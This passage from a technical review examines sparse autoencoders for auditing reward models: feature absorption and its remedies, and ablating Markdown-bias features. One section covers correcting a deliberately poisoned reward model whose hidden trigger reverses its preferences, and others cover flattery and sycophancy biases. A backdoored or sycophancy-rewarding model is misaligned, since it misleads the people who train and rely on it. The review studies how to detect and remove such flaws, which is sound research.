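Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and smaller sets that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. In every SAE, the best single features had lower F1 scores than the linear probes. Absorption explains only part of that gap, because some features also fired on the wrong words.

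Besides absorption, a feature in a TopK SAE can stay silent because other features outrank it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Full absorption brings a feature's score before the cutoff down to zero or below, so an auditor can often tell the two causes apart by checking that score. The two causes can also combine, if absorption lowers the score just enough for other features to outrank it.

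### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial activations built from four directions at right angles. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them all. When one direction (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. The SAE still recovered the other two directions perfectly.

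The sparsity penalty causes the feature to stay silent. In this experiment, the parent is present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, always with the parent, so the parent occurs without the child in 20%. Each direction has length 1 and is either fully present or absent. The SAE can give the parent and child separate features that fire together, or it can switch off the parent feature when the child is present and have the child feature write both directions.

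| | Parent only (20%) | Parent and child (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features, separate | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Active features, absorbed | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total activation strength, separate | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Total activation strength, absorbed | 1 | 1.41 | 0.271 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same. Absorption lowers the average number of active features, L0, from 0.30 to 0.25. It also lowers the L1 penalty, which depends on total activation strength. The 1.41 in the last row is √2, the length of the parent and child directions added together. This value applies when the SAE keeps each decoder direction at length 1. If decoder directions can be longer, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, total strength falls to 0.25.

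Their proof also covers partial absorption. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), the average strength in this example is 0.30 − 0.05δ. The loss falls as δ increases, so it keeps pushing training towards full absorption. A TopK SAE has no penalty on strength, but absorption frees one of its K places for a feature that can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial directions.

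Comparing decoder directions may not reveal that a feature stays silent on some inputs where its concept is present. If f is the parent direction and c is the child direction, the absorbed parent feature keeps the decoder direction f, so its decoder cosine with the parent concept is 1. Its encoder direction changes to f − c, whose cosine with the parent concept is only 0.71. This encoder gives 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are. A feature that matches a concept much better by decoder than by encoder is worth checking for absorption, although other things can cause such a mismatch.

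### How the reward ends up under the wrong name

Suppose flattery adds 0.5 to the reward and praising the user's code subtracts 0.1. Praise of code is a kind of flattery, so an answer that praises code gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The table shows how an SAE at the last layer would divide the reward with and without absorption.

| Answer | Total | Flattery, separate | Praise of code, separate | Flattery, absorbed | Praise of code, absorbed |
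|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user's writing | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Praises the user's code | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.4 |

Both versions give the right totals, but with absorption the model appears to reward praise for being about code, when it actually rewards such praise less than other flattery. Ablating the flattery feature on the code answer changes nothing, which could lead an auditor to conclude that flattery doesn't matter in coding conversations. Comparing the two answers is just as misleading, because the code answer appears to lose 0.5 for lack of flattery and gain 0.4 for praising code, although both answers flatter the user.

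The usual checks would not catch the mistake. "Praise of code" describes exactly when the absorbing feature fires, so the label would do well on detection and sensitivity tests. Ablating the feature would lower the reward by 0.4, as its attribution predicts. The label and the measured effect are correct, but the effect comes mostly from something the label doesn't single out.

Grouping features, which helps with a split concept, helps here only if the auditor knows which features to include. "Praise of code" is easy to guess, but few people would put a feature for the word "short" in a group about spelling. The projection test is more direct. The auditor divides the code feature's decoder direction into a part along the flattery direction and a remainder, then calculates the reward from each. In the example, the flattery part gives +0.5 and the remainder gives −0.1. The test needs a reliable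 flattery direction, and the division becomes ambiguous if the two concepts' directions overlap.

Several features could together absorb almost all of a flattery feature's activations. If praise of code, writing, looks and questions each had a feature that absorbed the general flattery direction, the flattery feature would fire only on rarer kinds of praise. Its average contribution would be close to zero, even if the model strongly rewarded flattery.

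Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models, and later tests of remedies used language models or images. None of these studies trained an SAE on a reward model, so their rates are a poor guide to how often a flattery or refusal feature would fail to activate in one. The cause of absorption is probably present in reward models, though, because preference data contain many concepts nested inside others, such as refusals to discuss weapons within refusals in general. The SAEs in *SAFER* and SARM also have about as many features as those that Chanin and colleagues tested. Either absorption or splitting could help explain why ablating the "I don't know" feature in Riggs's study removed only part of the penalty.

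Measuring absorption in a reward model would take a modified test, since the original relies on the model naming letters, which a reward model doesn't do. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version without ablation for late layers. It divides a feature's contribution along the concept direction by the activation's total component along that direction. In the code answer, the "praise of code" feature supplies 100% of the flattery direction and the flattery feature supplies none. An auditor could collect flattering answers, keep those on which the main flattery features are silent, and see which other features supply a large share of the flattery direction.

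### Making the general features work alone

The best-tested remedy changes how the SAE is trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) arranges the features in nested groups. Its main SAE has 65,536 features. During training, the SAE reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 features alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

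Suppose flattery is in the first group and praise of code is in a later one. If the flattery feature fires on an activation f + c, the first group's reconstruction misses only c, and its squared error is 1. If the feature doesn't fire, the reconstruction misses both f and c, and the error is 2. The full SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases, but absorption now increases the first group's error.

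In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had separate features for the two names, but it kept a general one that covered them.

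On the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 5%, compared with 49% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The two-point loss is small for most purposes, but an auditor should still check that the reconstruction preserves the rewards.

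The 5% rate may be optimistic for concepts such as flattery. First letters occur in every text, so their features can easily end up in the small early groups. Flattery is much rarer in general web text. If its feature ends up in the same group as "praise of code", the nested losses no longer discourage absorption between them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also warns that the same useful features are not guaranteed to appear across training runs or sparsity levels.

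### Tying specific features to general ones

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy of features into the SAE. It assigns specific child features to parent features and sets a child to zero whenever its parent is off. If "praise of code" is a child of "flattery", it can be active only when the flattery feature is also active, so it can't fully replace its parent.

This works only if the SAE finds the right parents. Cao and colleagues show that a feature firing whenever the child does is weak evidence that it is the parent, though earlier methods relied on this test. In one case, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired faintly on those words. Another feature fired on about 20% of tokens, had no clear meaning, and looked like the parent of many unrelated features. In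 a reward model, a feature that fires on every long answer could be mistaken for a parent in the same way.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the parent's and child's decoder directions should both point towards the child concept, as measured by a linear probe. They encourage this by training each level of the tree to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better, but many of the Tree SAEs' features never fired.

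*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. Tree SAE had the lowest absorption rate, 5.1%, but only 18.75% of its parent-child links passed all three checks, which tested whether the link held on new text, whether the child added anything beyond its parent, and whether a language model rated the relation as meaningful. Low absorption on first letters therefore doesn't guarantee that a flattery feature will have the right children. Shen and colleagues say that Tree SAE's lower L0, about 41 instead of 50, gave it an advantage on absorption. This is surprising because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs.

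The AG-SAE design lets a feature have several parents and includes a repair step that moves the absorbed part of a child's direction back to its parents. In the flattery example, the code feature fires at strength 1.41 and adds both f and c to the reconstruction. The repair replaces this with flattery and code praise, each at strength 1. Their contributions to the reward become +0.5 and −0.1, respectively, and the reconstruction stays the same.

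The repair can be useful to an auditor who already has a trained SAE. In one experiment, a single round reduced measured absorption from 42.1% to 28.1% and left reconstruction almost unchanged. About two thirds of the absorption remained, possibly because AG-SAE accepts a parent only if it is active on enough of the texts where the child fires, and a fully absorbed parent is silent on those texts.

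### Penalising overlapping features

Another remedy leaves out the hierarchy and changes the penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that ordinary sparsity penalties encourage absorption because they treat each text separately. Their cross-sample consistency penalty looks at a feature's activations across a whole batch. For each feature and its nearest neighbour by decoder direction, it computes

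penalty = cos² × (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

Here cos is the cosine between the two decoder directions, with negative values set to zero. Each z lists one feature's strengths across the batch, and its length ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. The training loss includes the average of this penalty over all features.

Suppose a batch has five flattering answers, one of which praises code. With separate features, the flattery feature fires five times and the code feature once, all at strength 1. With absorption, the flattery feature fires four times at strength 1, and the code feature fires once at strength 1.41.

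| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths, as in an L1 penalty | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 1.41 = 5.41 |
| Sum of lengths | 2.24 + 1 = 3.24 | 2 + 1.41 = 3.41 |
| Squared cosine of decoder directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Consistency penalty | 0 | 1.71 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that their new penalty, the sum of lengths, favours separate features under a condition that held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. The exceptions were mostly mild cases.

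The penalty doesn't distinguish absorption from legitimate similarity between two concepts, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it might cause the SAE to merge features for praise of good work and praise of poor work, which an auditor may need to keep separate.

The table compares absorption rates (in percent) on the first-letter task. All three studies used layer 12 or 13 of Gemma-2-2B, but their training text and SAE sizes differ, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons across columns.

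| SAE design | Bussmann and colleagues, L0 of 40 | Shen and colleagues, L0 of about 50 | Jin and colleagues, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49 | 51.4 | 19.1 |
| Matryoshka | 5 | 12.7 | 3.6 |
| Tree SAE | – | 5.1 | – |
| AG-SAE | – | 9.2 | – |
| Penalty on similar decoder directions alone | – | – | 8.2 |
| Consistency penalty | – | – | 6.6 |

Jin and colleagues prefer their consistency penalty to Matryoshka because it preserves the model's behaviour better. It scored 0.963 on their measure of how well the model's predictions survive reconstruction, and Matryoshka scored 0.960. Matryoshka is only 0.003 lower and nearly halves the absorption rate, so it looks like the better choice for an auditor mainly worried about silent features. The advantage over penalising decoder similarity alone is uncertain, because the margins of error for 6.6% and 8.2% overlap.

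### Choosing how many features can fire

Researchers can try an ordinary SAE with a higher L0 instead of training a new kind. Allowing more active features reduces the pressure to merge a parent into its child. In the table, ordinary SAEs show much less absorption at an L0 of 100 than at 40 or 50.

Chanin and colleagues found that features in very sparse SAEs were precise but missed many of the letters they should have fired on, while features in dense SAEs missed few but often fired on the wrong letter. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. These ranges are averages over letters, and features for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single L0 suited every letter.

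The best L0 also depends on whether the feature is used to detect a concept or to change the model's answer. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the feature for a word's real first letter and switched on the one for another letter, to make the model answer wrongly. This worked best with the narrower SAEs at an L0 of about 75 to 150, which is higher than the best range for detection in the same early layers.

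SARM keeps 192 features active, well above all of these ranges. If the same pattern holds in its reward model, its features would miss their concepts less often but fire on more unrelated text. The polite closing line among the examples for "ethical considerations" is consistent with this, but SARM differs from the Gemma SAEs in too many ways to be sure.

An auditor choosing among several SAEs for the same model could measure each one's precision and recall for flattery. Reconstruction error is a poor basis for this choice, because absorption lets an SAE rebuild activations equally well with fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting an SAE's size and sparsity can reduce absorption but not remove it.

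### When the general feature fires too weakly

A feature can be partly absorbed without going silent. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength slightly in their artificial data. When parent and child were both present at strength 1, the parent feature fired at only 0.22, and it switched off when the parent's true strength fell to 0.75. In another test, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. Partial absorption can therefore occur even when the child sometimes appears without its parent.

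Partial absorption is harder to notice because the feature still fires when its concept is present, so a recall test doesn't catch the problem. If the flattery feature fires at 0.22 on answers that praise code, it contributes 0.11 to the reward instead of 0.5, and the code feature supplies the other 0.29 of the 0.4 total. The auditor would see the flattery feature fire on every such answer and conclude that flattery has little effect on the reward there. Comparing the feature's strength on equally flattering answers about different subjects could reveal the problem.

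Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, include this weaker form in a broader test. They require a parent feature to be more general than its children, and the children to be related to each other. The remaining requirements concern how the features fire:

- When the child fires, the parent should fire too.
- When both fire, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child.
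- When the parent fires, at least one of its children often should as well.
- The parent's strength should rise with that of its strongest active child.

The first requirement detects full absorption. The last detects what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent feature activates more weakly when the child feature activates more strongly.

In tests on images, the features of existing SAE designs, including some meant to produce a hierarchy, generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically damaged these hierarchies. A low absorption rate on the first-letter task therefore isn't enough reason to trust how strongly a general feature fires. The results may not carry over to text, but all four firing requirements would be easy to check on a reward model's SAE once someone has proposed the parent-child pairs.

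### The opposite problem, under the same name

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the reverse, where one general feature replaces the specific ones. For example, a "fruit" feature fires for apples and pears, which have no features of their own. The paper calculates when this gives the SAE a lower training loss.

Suppose k members of a family are present at once. Each adds the shared direction plus its own direction of length α, and every active feature costs λ. Using k specific features gives no error and costs λk. A single shared feature costs λ but loses all the individual parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when

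λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For example, suppose α is 0.5 and an answer praises the user's code, writing and question, so k = 3. The shared flattery feature gives a lower loss if λ is above 0.375. If the answer praises only the code, the shared feature always gives a higher loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active features and still leaves an error.

In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. This agreement is expected, because the simulations compared the same two quantities as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for a small language model, the balance between shared and specific directions also followed the predicted order across families of nouns. However, the theory doesn't predict which individual feature will stand for the family. Adding a parent direction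 to the model also had about the same effect as adding a child direction.

The two meanings matter when choosing a remedy. According to the *HiPACE* analysis, if Matryoshka training fixes a general feature in the first group, the SAE drops the specific features once λ exceeds α². In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25. A design that keeps the flattery feature active could therefore make the SAE more likely to lose "praise of code". The auditor would then correctly see +0.5 for flattery, but the −0.1 for praising code would be left in the reconstruction error.

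## Can a bias be removed by switching features off?

If a few features isolate a concept, switching them off should remove its effect on the reward and leave the model's other judgements alone. If splitting or absorption has occurred, part of the effect would remain. If the features also track something else, switching them off would remove useful judgements too. Sun and colleagues ran this test on Markdown formatting, which many reward models favour regardless of the answer's content. Their method, SteerRM, does not require retraining the reward model.

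### Ten features for Markdown

SteerRM works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes questions with Markdown answers, then strips out the markup without changing the wording. Sun and colleagues kept 500 pairs, split equally between code, mathematics, reasoning and general chat.
2. Both versions go through the reward model and a public SAE for its base model, with 131,072 features per layer. Each feature's strength is averaged over the tokens.
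3. For each feature, subtract the strength in the plain version from the strength in the Markdown version. Compute the mean and the spread of this difference over all pairs, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1.
4. Divide the rescaled mean by the rescaled spread plus a small constant. This is the strength-stability score.
5. Among the features in layers 0 to 9 that are more active on Markdown, take the ten with the highest scores.
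6. When the model scores an answer, set these features to zero and replace the activation at their layers with what the SAE decodes from the rest.

Suppose one feature has a rescaled mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.02. Ignoring the constant, they score 2 and 10, so a small, steady response to Markdown scores higher than a large, erratic one. The formula doesn't include the reward, so it finds features that respond to formatting, such as the bold-type feature 10175, whether or not the model rewards that formatting.

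### Results on six reward models

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the better answer has the richer style, Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and Hard accuracy covers the three in which the worse answer has the richer style. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three measures.

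Sun and colleagues tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. On average, switching off ten features raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. They then took the ten features found on the Skywork model and switched them off in the other five. The table gives the changes in points.

| Reward model | Own features: Easy | Normal | Hard | Skywork's features: Easy | Normal | Hard |
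|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | – | – | – |
| QRM | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 | −11.9 | −3.4 | +8.6 |
| URM | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | −11.2 | −1.1 | +14.2 |
| Allen AI, base | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 | −13.1 | −3.2 | +1.3 |
| Allen AI, instruct | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 | −14.8 | −0.1 | +8.2 |
| Tulu 3 | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 |

The left half of the table is roughly what we would expect if the features carried a bonus for Markdown, since such a bonus raises accuracy on Easy pairs, lowers it on Hard pairs and cancels out on Normal ones. But most of the style bias remains. Easy accuracy averaged 42 points above Hard accuracy before the edit and 30 points above it afterwards.

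Some of the remaining bias is presumably a preference for length. One of the three Hard pairings compares a concise answer with a detailed one in plain text, so switching off Markdown features shouldn't affect it. If that pairing didn't change, the 7.3-point average gain would mean an average gain of about 11 points on the other two. Sun and colleagues report only the averages, so we can't tell whether their features isolate formatting or also encode length. Separate results for each pairing would settle this.

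The gain also depends heavily on the exact list of features. When Sun and colleagues used 100 answer pairs instead of 500, six of the original ten features stayed, but Skywork's Hard gain shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4. With 500 pairs taken from the benchmark itself, seven of the original ten stayed and the gain grew to 13.2.

### The same features in another model

The most troubling result is that switching off Skywork's features reduced Tulu's Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% while raising its Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%. Tulu now did better when the style cue pointed to the wrong answer, so the edit overcorrected for the bias. Tulu also lost 10.4 points on Normal pairs, where both answers have the same style and there is no formatting shortcut to remove.

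Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu relies on these features to judge clarity or structure. If so, "Markdown" may be a fair name for what triggers the features in both models but a poor guide to how they affect Tulu's reward. An auditor who finds harmful features in one model can't assume that removing them from a closely related model is safe.

In a smaller test on politeness, Sun and colleagues took 200 plain-text pairs on mathematics and code and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a net loss of nine pairs. Switching off politeness features, found in the same way as the Markdown ones, raised accuracy to 66.0%. They don't report how the edited model did on the original pairs. If it improved there too, part of the recovery was unrelated to politeness.

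### What the borrowed autoencoder changes by itself

SteerRM changes more than ten features. Ordinary ablation leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, but step 6 throws it away.

Even in layers 0 to 9, the only ones where the borrowed SAEs fit well, the squared error is about 70 times as large in the worst layer as in the best. Sun and colleagues also found that replacing the activation with its reconstruction, while leaving every feature on, moves the reward by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reward gaps of those sizes correspond to preference probabilities of 66% and 76%.

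The measurement covers single answers, so it can't show how much of this shift cancels when two answers are compared. SteerRM also typically edits three to five layers at once, and the errors may add up.

Sun and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run the benchmark with the SAE reconstructions in place and no features switched off. An SAE that reconstructs Markdown tokens badly could weaken the formatting bias by itself, so the gain may not come from switching off the ten features. Reconstruction error might also explain why similar lists of features gave such different gains, because using a feature from a new layer adds that layer's error. Subtracting only the ten features' vectors would avoid this problem.

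### A rival that was bound to fail

Sun and colleagues call sparse features a prerequisite for effective debiasing, because a simpler method did badly. That method averages the difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer, then subtracts the mean from every answer's activations. In Skywork, Easy accuracy dropped to 20.8% and Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, so the model picked the plainer answer about 80% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Overall accuracy across the six models ranged from 47.6% to 59.5%.

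Subtracting the same amount from every answer is a weak baseline. Suppose Markdown answers sit at 1 on a formatting axis and plain answers at 0. Subtracting 1 from both moves them to 0 and −1, which are the same distance apart as before. At the last layer, the shift would cancel out of the reward gap. At earlier layers, it pushes plain answers to values that the later layers have probably rarely received, which is a more likely cause of the collapse in accuracy than entangled concepts. Switching off a formatting feature instead moves the Markdown answer to 0 and leaves the plain answer at 0.

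Projection would be a fairer rival. If v is the mean difference scaled to length 1, projection computes

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Both answers in the example then end up at 0. Projection can use the same 500 pairs and needs no SAE, so it would test whether the SAE contributes anything beyond a direction. If projection matched SteerRM on Hard pairs without lowering accuracy on Normal ones, the features would help describe the edit but wouldn't be needed to make it. If projection did lower Normal accuracy, Sun and colleagues would have evidence that formatting and quality share directions that the SAE separates.

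Concept erasure is stricter than switching features off. One version trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations for Markdown text from those for plain text, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Any remaining formatting bias would have to come from information that isn't linearly readable at that layer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied projection to the last activation of five reward models. At that point it amounts to editing the reward head, because

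w_r · h′ = (w_r − (w_r · v) v) · h

When Fein and colleagues removed a length direction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. It stayed at 70.1% when they removed a direction for expressions of uncertainty. In an older model that favoured long answers, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. So removing a direction without an SAE doesn't necessarily do serious damage to a reward model, although they worked at the last layer and didn't test Markdown.

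Projection failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't use it to lower the models' reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer without also lowering the reward for agreeing with a right one, or causing other trade-offs. Sycophancy would be a much better test for SAE features than Markdown is. If switching off a few features lowered only the reward for agreeing with wrong answers, that would show a clear advantage over projecting out a single direction.

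### Cheaper methods with similar scores

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried two other edits on the same benchmark. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character in the answer. The other finds individual neurons that track length, bold type and three other surface properties, and fixes them at their median values. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted each training pair based on its estimated effect on the benchmark and retrained the model. The table again shows changes in points. The two Gemma 2B models are different versions from the same family.

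| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten SAE features off | Six Llama models, average | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Ten SAE features off | GRM, Gemma 2B | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 |
| Length penalty | GRM, Gemma 2B | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX, Llama 3 | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Neurons fixed at median | GRM, Gemma 2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Neurons fixed at median | FsfairX, Llama 3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
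| Reweighted training data | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

A penalty based only on character count produces almost the same pattern as SteerRM. The two methods may well fix different pairings, but the pattern alone is poor evidence that the ten features isolate formatting.

The neuron edit did little to improve accuracy, but it supports Sun and colleagues' finding that formatting features sit mainly in layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, so they couldn't have found features in later layers. Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer and also found most of their bias neurons in the early layers.

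Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of answers, including benchmark accuracy, can distinguish an edit that removes a bias from one that redirects a chatbot's training towards a related bias. In their experiment, a length penalty during RLHF shortened a chatbot's answers as intended, but also made the chatbot overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Similarly, a chatbot that no longer earns a bonus for bold type might use more exclamation marks instead. To test whether this happens with SteerRM, researchers would have to train a chatbot on its rewards, or use them to pick the best of many answers, and track several biases at once.

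### Features that change when the wording does

Sun and colleagues started from a bias they could name, whereas *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the model's mistakes. The researchers provoked these by rewording answers, adding remarks about the answers' quality or, in one deliberately poisoned model, putting a hidden trigger in the prompt. They then studied the answer pairs on which these changes reversed the model's preference.

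The paper defines an unstable feature in terms of these changes. Let z_j be feature j's average strength over an answer's tokens, and let

d_j = | z_j(better answer) − z_j(worse answer) |

Feature j is unstable if the average of d_j changes by more than a chosen threshold when the pairs are altered. Suppose feature j has strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 in the two answers, so d_j is 0.5. If rewording changes the strengths to 0.4 and 0.3, d_j drops to 0.1, and the feature is unstable at any threshold below 0.4.

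However, if the strengths swap to 0.3 and 0.8, d_j is still 0.5 and the feature counts as stable, although it now favours the other answer. The researchers recognise this and use a different measure to choose features for correction. The definition also leaves out the reward, so an unstable feature may have no influence on the reversal.

### Spotting altered pairs

The researchers trained their SAEs on the reward models' own activations at layer 12, which avoids the poor fit of an SAE borrowed from another model. They then trained a small classifier to detect altered pairs from the differences d_j. On reworded answers from Anthropic's HH data, it was right 94.6% of the time for a Skywork model based on Llama. The same kind of classifier using raw activations was right 50.9% of the time, about as good as guessing. When a different language model did the rewording, the SAE classifier was right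 72.5% of the time and the raw-activation classifier 53.5%, so the SAE classifier had partly learned patterns specific to the first model's rewording.

The gap is surprising because an SAE computes its features from the raw activations and can't add information to them. The order of operations probably explains it. The raw method averages activations over tokens, so opposite values can cancel. For example, +1 and −1 average to 0, just as two zeros do. The SAE applies its ReLU to each token first, which turns +1 and −1 into 1 and 0. These average to 0.5, so the SAE average keeps some information about individual tokens that the raw average loses.

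If that is the reason, an SAE with random weights might do well too. In the paper, principal components, another way of re-expressing activations, did no better than raw activations on rewording. But they are linear, so averaging them loses the same information as averaging raw activations. A random encoder with a ReLU would be a more useful control, especially since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random parts can score well on other tests.

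### Two ways to correct the reward

The first correction, feature steering, finds the 200 features whose average strength rises most when the answers are altered, and multiplies them by a factor at or just below zero. The second, residual correction, leaves the network unchanged and trains a new linear layer on all 16,384 features, whose output is added to the reward. The layer is trained to restore the right order in altered pairs and to keep its output near zero for the originals.

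The table gives accuracy on the original and altered HH pairs. Before correction, accuracy is 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the altered ones, because the researchers kept only pairs that the model judged correctly before they were altered and incorrectly afterward. The baseline without an SAE again subtracts a fixed mean vector.

| Model and change | Mean vector: original / altered | Feature steering: original / altered | Residual correction: original / altered |
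|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama, reworded | 93.2 / 8.0 | 85.8 / 29.5 | 93.8 / 20.5 |
| Skywork Llama, remarks added | 86.5 / 10.3 | 83.9 / 25.2 | 96.1 / 81.3 |
| Skywork Qwen, reworded | 79.8 / 28.6 | 76.8 / 44.0 | 93.5 / 33.3 |
| Skywork Qwen, remarks added | 47.6 / 40.8 | 74.8 / 60.5 | 93.9 / 95.2 |
| Poisoned model, hidden trigger | 98.1 / 0.8 | 95.6 / 95.1 | 97.7 / 21.3 |

Random scoring would get half of the altered pairs right, so the results for rewording are weak. Residual correction works well against added remarks, and feature steering removes almost all of the hidden trigger's effect.

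In a control on the poisoned model, the choice of features mattered for triggers and added remarks but hardly at all for rewording. Switching off 200 random features restored 14.1% of the triggered pairs, compared with 95.1% for the selected features. The corresponding figures were 27.0% and 50.4% for pairs with added remarks, and 34.8% and 35.4% for reworded pairs. This is probably because a trigger or a stock remark activates a few specific features, while rewording changes many features slightly.

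Feature steering has the same flaw as SteerRM, since it also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. For the Qwen model, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8% in all four experiments, even though each used features selected from different data. The reconstruction is the most likely common cause. Residual correction avoids this damage and kept accuracy between 82.6% and 84.3%.

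### Does the correction need concepts?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* never names its features. Detection requires only that original and altered pairs produce different patterns, and feature steering requires only a list of numbers. Residual correction is even less like switching off a concept, because it spreads its adjustment over thousands of features. Most of the repair on the poisoned model didn't need an SAE, since the same correction trained on raw activations restored 74.9% of the pairs with added remarks, compared with 92.0% for SAE features.

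The researchers trace the selected features back to individual words, and the added remarks and the trigger stand out clearly. But the same features might fire on other texts for good reasons. Suppose one of the 200 features responds to warnings. A warning is a distraction in the altered pairs, but it may be the most important sentence in an answer about mixing cleaning products. Switching the feature off could stop both warnings from affecting the model's score. An auditor would therefore still need to name the features and test them on ordinary answers before deciding that they are safe to remove.

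## When do features reveal more than labelled probes or reading the data?

Sun and colleagues were looking for Markdown from the start, and simpler methods reduced style bias about as well as switching off SAE features did. Peng and colleagues think this is typical, and argue that SAEs may have little advantage for acting on concepts people already have in mind but are powerful tools for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

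A concept counts as unknown if it is a result of the task rather than an input to it. A researcher has to think of flattery before asking whether an answer flatters the user, but can ask what preferred answers have in common without any concept in mind. The answer may be a familiar concept, but it still counts as unknown because the researcher couldn't have said in advance that it was the one that mattered.

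Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do worse than probes and prompts on known concepts. A probe trained on the original activation can use information that the SAE's reconstruction loses. Chatbots learn to follow instructions, so asking for a concept usually works better than increasing a feature's activation. But nobody can train a probe or write a prompt for a concept they haven't thought of.

Discovery can also work with less accurate features. A flattery feature that misses two thirds of flattering answers is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea of checking for flattery. A person or a language model can then label every answer for flattery and see whether flattering answers win more often. This check doesn't use the feature, so the answers the feature missed don't affect the result. If this is right, absorption and splitting matter much less for discovery than for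 detection.

### Known concepts on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. The activations came from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

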